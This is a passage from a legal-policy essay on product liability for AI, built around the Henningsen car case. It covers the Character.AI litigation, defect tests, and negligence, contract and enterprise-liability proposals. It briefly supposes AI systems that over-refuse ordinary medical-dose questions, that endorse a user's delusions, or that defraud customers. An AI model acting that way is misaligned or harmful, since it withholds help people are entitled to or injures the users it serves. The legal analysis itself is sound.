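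The ruling settled less than its fame suggests, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. This judge also accepted the product theory only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the theory. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) rightly says only that Character.AI "may be considered" a product.

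In April 2026, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) wrote in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts were still grappling with such claims. They also reported that in March a Los Angeles jury found social media companies negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms. That verdict suggests that a plaintiff with good evidence of carelessness may not need strict liability. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) predicts that disclaimers, licences and the "service" label will lose their practical force well before a verdict, once jurors believe that a different design would have prevented the harm. But this is a practitioner's forecast about juries, and judges can still enforce a liability cap even if jurors dislike it.

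Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. As introduced, it would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

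The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems used online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Like the 1985 directive, it bars manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract, so a $240 cap would have no effect on a claim under it. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

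### What would count as a defect

Even if an AI system is a product, the injured person must show that it was defective. The *Henningsen* jury could infer a defect because a new car had swerved on a smooth road and nothing else explained it. The Restatement (Third) permits a similar inference when an accident is the kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully account for it.

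Rustad would apply this to driverless cars. If a programming error shuts down the operating system and the car crashes, the passenger would have to show that the car malfunctioned in proper use and that nobody had altered or misused it in a way that probably caused the failure, but she would not have to find the error. The Restatement's test for design defects might otherwise require her to propose a better version of millions of lines of code, which Peck considers unreasonable. The inference is weaker when a person shares control with the machine. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that even a detailed investigation may not show whether a crash resulted from poor human oversight, bad sensor programming or a deeper flaw in the AI.

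Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, worries that defects could become too easy to prove, according to the ALI Adviser's summary of his July 2026 article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. The Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. AI developers, however, typically give a safeguard a goal, such as "filter harmful content". Any harm the safeguard was supposed to prevent then departs from the developer's intention and makes the developer strictly liable, however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises firms for adding safeguards.

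The problem arises only if courts treat the goal as the specification. A developer could record that it designed a filter to stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, then argue that an occasional miss was part of the design. Geistfeld would rather change the test to ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, which he regards as the original meaning of Section 402A. He builds on the work of Michael Green, who disagreed with Priest about what the drafters meant, and reads the section as containing a tort warranty, so privity, disclaimers and notice rules do not limit it.

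Helen Henningsen would probably have won under this test. Nobody expects the steering of a ten-day-old car to fail at 20 miles per hour, and Francis's warranty of reasonable fitness protected much the same expectation. A driverless car that swerved into a wall would be almost as easy a case. A chatbot is harder, because its users know it makes mistakes, and the harm often depends partly on what they do with its answers. The injured person may well have a complete transcript, which is better evidence than a crushed steering assembly but cannot establish how safe an answer consumers were entitled to expect.

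Much would then depend on warnings, since Geistfeld reasons that consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be free of risk. A developer might try to use a warning to avoid liability that it could not disclaim. A sentence buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that disputes over warnings often depend on how visible, timely and frequent they were. If the test depends on what consumers expect, even a prominent warning might count against bystanders who never saw it.

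## The case for contracts, negligence or a mixed rule

Some writers who study this history do not want AI developers held liable as Chrysler was. Some would let developers and customers divide the risk by contract, some would hold developers liable only for negligence, and some would vary the rule with the kind of harm.

### A return to contract

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, draws a lesson nearly opposite to Sharkey's. He called the growth of liability since the mid-twentieth century a failure in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025. He accepts that Traynor and Prosser were trying to solve real problems and hoped for a "race to the top" on safety. But he blames the system they built for driving vaccine makers out of the market, raising malpractice premiums 30 percent a year around 1980, and removing diving boards from swimming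 pools. He also objects that judges overrode contracts with little basis in earlier law. That fairly describes what Francis did to Chrysler's disclaimer, but Ball quotes *Vandermark* and never mentions *Henningsen*.

Several of Ball's examples do not concern products. Patients who sue doctors generally have to prove negligence, the standard he recommends as the milder one. He also writes that a manufacturer became liable once a consumer proved that its product had caused harm, but he leaves out the need to prove a defect.

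Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* would keep disclaimers for ordinary software, where they have survived, unlike Chrysler's in *Henningsen*. For AI, the essay considers the status quo the riskiest option, because judges created strict liability without waiting for legislatures and could extend it to AI in the same way. It discusses two compromises, a regulator and a safe harbour for developers that follow good industry practice. It then sketches a new system in which a business that puts an AI agent to work would agree with the developer on who bears which risks, with AI systems negotiating for both sides. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars in cover and a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic facts about their models. In exchange, participating developers would be immune from tort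 claims.

### Negligence for general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), favors relying mainly on negligence law for harm caused by foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers cannot charge for all the good these models do, so he argues that making them pay for all the harm would lead them to withhold useful services.

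Suppose a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves will train its model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet.

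Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil reply that the law should keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for suppressing a particular answer, and that nobody could administer a subsidy for each useful capability. His argument is convincing for information that most people use well, but weaker for plain malfunctions, since society loses little if developers suppress those. He is open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's clearly psychotic delusions.

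Negligence also covers more situations. Product liability applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not help the victims of a dangerous model that an employee stole from a developer's servers. Under negligence law, a court could hold the developer responsible for poor security. But negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it to cases such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer.

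Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer a developer's carelessness from a clear malfunction, much as the *Escola* majority let a jury infer it from a broken bottle. This would spare people harmed by AI the problem of proof that defeated Mrs. Henningsen's negligence claim at trial. The developer could still try to persuade the jurors that it had taken reasonable care.

Sharkey expects lawsuits to encourage safety research, but Ramakrishnan fears that developers will avoid looking for dangers because whatever they find can become evidence against them. He thinks strict liability might make this worse. He proposes regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate.

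### A different rule for each kind of harm

Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey have since argued, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), that no single rule suits every AI system. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI systems as products, or to treat them all as services. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the application and the injury. The opacity of AI worries them less, because a court can judge a developer's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its answer. Henderson, in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), also opposes one strict rule for all AI, because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks.

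Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. The rule would not require a defect, so it goes further than either *Henningsen* or Section 402A. An agency would award fixed benefits, as in workers' compensation, and victims would give up their state tort claims.

Logue argues that this is justified under three conditions. First, the firm must be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Second, consumers must have little reason to avoid the risk themselves, which he argues is the case partly because health insurers do not raise premiums for people who use dangerous AI products. Third, the remaining injuries must be scattered enough to insure. Investment advice fails the third condition because a falling market hurts many investors at once, so he would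 instead subject it to a heightened duty of care and rules against disloyal advice.

The two approaches lead to different results for medical chatbots. Suppose a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies. Logue counts medical AI among the physical risks, so the firms would pay. Ramakrishnan would not hold a careful developer liable, because paying for every such death could discourage a service that helps most of its users. Fixed benefits would reduce that effect but not remove it.

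### What car buyers could bargain for

Ball's contracts would work only if customers could bargain for better terms, which Francis thought car buyers could not do. George Priest challenged that reasoning in a 1981 article, using *Henningsen* as his main example of the mistake. *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (Whitford, 1982) describes his study of 62 warranties that manufacturers issued in 1974. If powerful firms impose bad terms, warranties should offer worse coverage when the firm has a large market share or the industry has few sellers. Priest found neither pattern.

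Priest proposed that a warranty assigns each loss to whoever can prevent it, or insure against it, most cheaply. A refrigerator warranty excludes dislodged shelves because the owner can put one back for less than a repairman would charge. If he was right, judges who override warranties make defects more common and hurt poorer buyers most.

Whitford agreed that such considerations influence warranties but denied that they fully explain them. Both dryer warranties in the sample excluded consequential damages, meaning losses beyond the product itself, while none of the warranties for kitchen ranges did. He doubted that dryers injure people in more varied ways than ranges, and suspected that such differences often depended on how much a lawyer had helped draft the warranties. Firms may also have been generous in 1974 because Congress was considering a law on warranties. He added that Kessler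 had never predicted that bigger firms would offer worse terms, though he conceded that the *Henningsen* court came close to saying this about concentrated industries.

Priest's sample also came too late to show what manufacturers would have offered Mrs. Henningsen if courts had enforced warranties as written. By 1974, as Whitford noted, excluding liability for personal injury had little legal effect, because victims could sue in tort.

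Kahle (1972), in *New Car Warranties*, a study for the Hawaii legislature, found that car makers had limited their warranties to 90 days or 4,000 miles for thirty years. In 1960 all four domestic manufacturers raised the limit to 12 months or 12,000 miles for their 1961 models. *Henningsen* was decided the same year, but Kahle attributes the change to a recession and slipping sales.

Chrysler then broke with the other manufacturers by guaranteeing the engine and other power-train parts of its 1963 cars for five years or 50,000 miles, and it built its advertising around the offer. Its sales rose 40 percent in 1963, and its market share grew from 9.6 percent in 1962 to 15.4 percent by 1966. The other manufacturers matched the guarantee for their 1967 cars, and coverage now included steering. Kahle puts Ford's warranty cost at $110 to $120 for each 1967 car, compared with $50 to $60 a car the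 year before for the industry apart from Chrysler. The companies cut back their guarantees starting with the 1969 models.

Manufacturers could therefore compete on warranties, and Francis's inference from their uniform terms was too pessimistic. But they competed on only part of the contract. Whitford's *Law and the Consumer Transaction* (1968) shows that the 1967 warranties of the three biggest makers still offered only repair or replacement and disclaimed all other liability for quality. Under those terms, Mrs. Henningsen would still have received nothing for her injuries. Manufacturers could easily advertise the number of years a warranty lasted, but few buyers would have compared the exclusions, so a manufacturer had little to gain by dropping them.

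Chrysler and General Motors abandoned the arrangement behind Chrysler's privity defence, in which the manufacturer gave its warranty to the dealer, who gave one to the buyer. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Extends Warranty* (1963) reported that Chrysler would warrant its 1964 models directly to the owner. General Motors had made the same change a year earlier.

An AI negotiator might do better than those buyers. It could read every clause and put a price on the exclusions that people overlook, which would give developers a reason to compete on them. That would address Francis's concern that a layman would not understand what he was giving up. But his main objection was that the buyer had nowhere else to go, and a skilled negotiator helps with that only if the other side can change the terms. If developers' agents had no more authority to do so than Bloomfield's staff did, the negotiation would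 be a formality. A court could check by asking whether negotiation had actually changed the terms. It should also ask who built the customer's agent, since one that runs on the developer's own model may not bargain very hard.

Ball has business customers in mind. For someone paying $20 a month, the minimum terms that legislators set would probably matter more than negotiation.

### People outside the contract

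Helen Henningsen had not bargained with anyone. A reader commenting on Ball's second essay objects that contracts cannot settle what a careless developer owes to a stranger. The stranger does not have to make a deal, and the terms she would accept depend on what tort law would give her without one. The developer's obligation to her rests on the duty of care familiar from *MacPherson*. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a contract can sometimes limit this duty but does not create it.

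Under Ball's proposal, the AI negotiators could estimate the chance of harm to outsiders and write compensation for them into the contract. A bystander might be better off with a guaranteed payment than with years of litigation. But Ball does not say whether the developer's immunity would also block her own lawsuit. If it did, she would be bound by the value two machines had set on her injuries without consulting her, as Chrysler wanted Mrs. Henningsen to be bound by other people's terms. Otherwise, courts would still have to choose between negligence and strict liability for everyone outside the contract.

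He sets catastrophes apart, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while using an AI scientist. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, so liability does little to prevent them. He suggests technical standards or collective insurance, like the federally backed scheme for nuclear power. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because liability gives a firm no further reason to be careful once the damage exceeds what it could pay. They would turn to regulation. Henderson also favours special legislation for catastrophes. This is one of the few points on which supporters of contract and of tort largely agree.

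### Did liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability did much for many widely sold products. Firms already lose customers when their products hurt people, and they must obey safety regulations. Polinsky and Shavell argue that lawsuits may add little to these pressures, citing studies of several common products. Lawsuits also cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. The two economists accept that liability may be worth having where market pressure and regulation are weak.

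Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence falls far short of showing that liability has no effect. They also argued that a lawsuit lets a victim hold a wrongdoer to account, a benefit that a count of accidents and costs leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell remained sceptical in their answer in the same journal.

The effect of liability on car safety is very hard to isolate. Most states adopted Section 402A's rule in the decade after 1964, and in 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let federal regulators set safety standards and require recalls. Either change could have contributed to the safer cars of the 1970s. Comparing states that adopted the rule early with those that adopted it late would not help much, because manufacturers sold largely the same cars in every state.

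Small aircraft provide a cleaner test. Victims could once sue a manufacturer over almost any plane it had built, however old. In 1994 Congress ended that liability for small aircraft once they reached 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to estimate how liability affected accidents. As Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) explains, the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier, so the new law could not have changed their design, but it could change how owners and pilots behaved. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes the finding that the end of liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, largely because of modest changes in how much and how people flew.

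This is good evidence that some users take more care when they cannot expect compensation from the manufacturer. It provides little evidence about whether liability makes new planes safer, since their makers remained liable for 18 years. But it counts against Logue's second condition, at least for skilled users who control the risk. A programmer who decides how much access to give an AI agent resembles a pilot in that respect, whereas a passenger in a driverless car could hardly prevent a crash by being more careful.

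Liability can also discourage safer products if courts treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) raises this possibility, but describes the overall record as mixed, with lawsuits prompting new safety measures in some cases. A driverless car could face this problem if it crashed less often than human drivers but in ways no human would.

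Developers should be careful about relying on Polinsky and Shavell, whose article concerns harm to a manufacturer's own customers. Unlike those customers, a pedestrian can't respond to the risk by taking her business elsewhere. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell himself preferred strict liability combined with subsidies over negligence for controlling risky activities. The case against liability also depends partly on strong regulation, but Ramakrishnan calls the rules that foundation models must meet before release "anemic".

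### Drivers and deployers

Most lawsuits over car crashes are against a careless driver rather than the manufacturer, and the driver's insurer pays. Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2010 Restatement comment that courts do not require car dealers to check customers' licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

This suggests that the deployer or user of an AI system should usually be the first party liable for harm the system causes, with compulsory insurance so that victims get paid. Another reader of Ball's essay thinks that business users already carry most of the burden. For example, a hiring software vendor can tell a rejected applicant that the employer made the decision.

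The comparison with cars works best where the deployer has something like a driver's control. A company that lets an AI agent send emails to its customers can limit what the agent does and read what it writes. But it cannot find a fault in the model's training, any more than Mrs. Henningsen could have found one in her car's steering. Under car law, a crash victim can sue the driver for careless driving, the manufacturer for a defect, or both if both contributed. In a driverless car, though, the passenger may do no driving, and a wrong turn that a driver's insurer would once have paid for may be a fault in the developer's software.
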